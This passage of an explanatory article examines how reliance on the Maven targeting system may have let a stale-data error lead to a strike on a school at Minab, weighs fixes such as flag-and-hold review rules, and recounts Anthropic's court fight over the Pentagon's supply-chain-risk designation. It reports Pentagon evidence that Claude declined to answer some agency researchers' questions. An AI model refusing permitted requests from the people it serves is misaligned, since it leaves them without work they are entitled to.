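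This account is hard to reconcile with CNN's. If staff ignored warnings about old data, then some software did flag the problem and people failed to act on it. The warnings may have appeared in a different program from Maven, or different people may have seen them. The Pentagon's report could settle this.

It is also unknown whether an algorithm ranked the school highly or merely passed it along with every other site on the base. The Decoder reports that Claude, working within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but no public evidence connects Claude to this target. The best-supported conclusion is that heavy reliance on Maven made an existing error less likely to be caught. Estimating how much less likely would require knowing how often Central Command's reviewers caught such errors before they had Maven.

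### More checking or better software?

Critics of fast targeting take Minab as proof that speed weakens checking. Maven reduced work that had taken hours to a few minutes. Staff could have spent the saved time on verification, but commanders used it to attack more places sooner. When people had to handle each file to prepare a target list, they had some chance of noticing that a naval base had a playground. With the list ready in minutes, fewer people may look closely at each file.

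Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, puts more of the blame on people. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and described targeting as a neglected career that had declined over two decades. He could hardly find people for the work as early as 2017, long before Maven was in wide use, so faster targeting didn't cause the shortage, though it made it more dangerous.

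The opposite reading is that the military had too little software, or at least too few connections between its systems. A program that searched every database could have found the analyst's note in seconds. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag sites for a person to examine. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind each target for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work says the feature has already caught some anomalies, but nobody has published how many or how serious they were.

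Such a check would probably have flagged the school, which operated openly, but it would also flag many valid targets. As an invented example, suppose that 5 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and that the program flags 4 of those and a tenth of the rest. Reviewers would get about 104 warnings, only 4 of them real. At 20 minutes each, checking them all would take about 35 hours, or a day's work for five people. But with about 25 false alarms for every real one, a tired officer with a deadline might start dismissing the warnings. If CNN's sources are right, something like this happened before Minab.

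Better-connected software therefore needs a rule about what happens after a warning. One option is to hold back any flagged target until a named person has examined it and recorded why it is valid. The school would then have stayed off the first day's list unless someone had decided that it was still a military site. The delay would matter little for most fixed targets, since a naval base will still be there the next day. The rule would be harder to follow for a missile launcher that is about to move.

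In July, lawmakers introduced a bill that would make commanders check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source. That requirement might not have helped, because the old target database was itself a non-AI source and had the wrong information. A second source is useful only if someone has updated it separately from the first.

### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is partly about whether a supplier can limit what the military does with its AI. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, then insisted that September on access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the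 company a supply chain risk under two laws, which let it bar contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

The Pentagon argues that it can't depend on a supplier whose terms might interfere with an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the department's evidence that Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused requests during active operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC in November that the company's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic describes a narrower set of restrictions.

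The two limits Anthropic described might not have kept Claude out of Maven's target lists, because people approve those strikes. According to Freedom Bunker, CNBC reported that the military used the company's models in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed. Michael said in November that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for war activities.

Each side has won in court. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that the law behind that designation doesn't require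 hostile intent, and that the Pentagon had acted because of the disputed contract term, not the company's advocacy.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.
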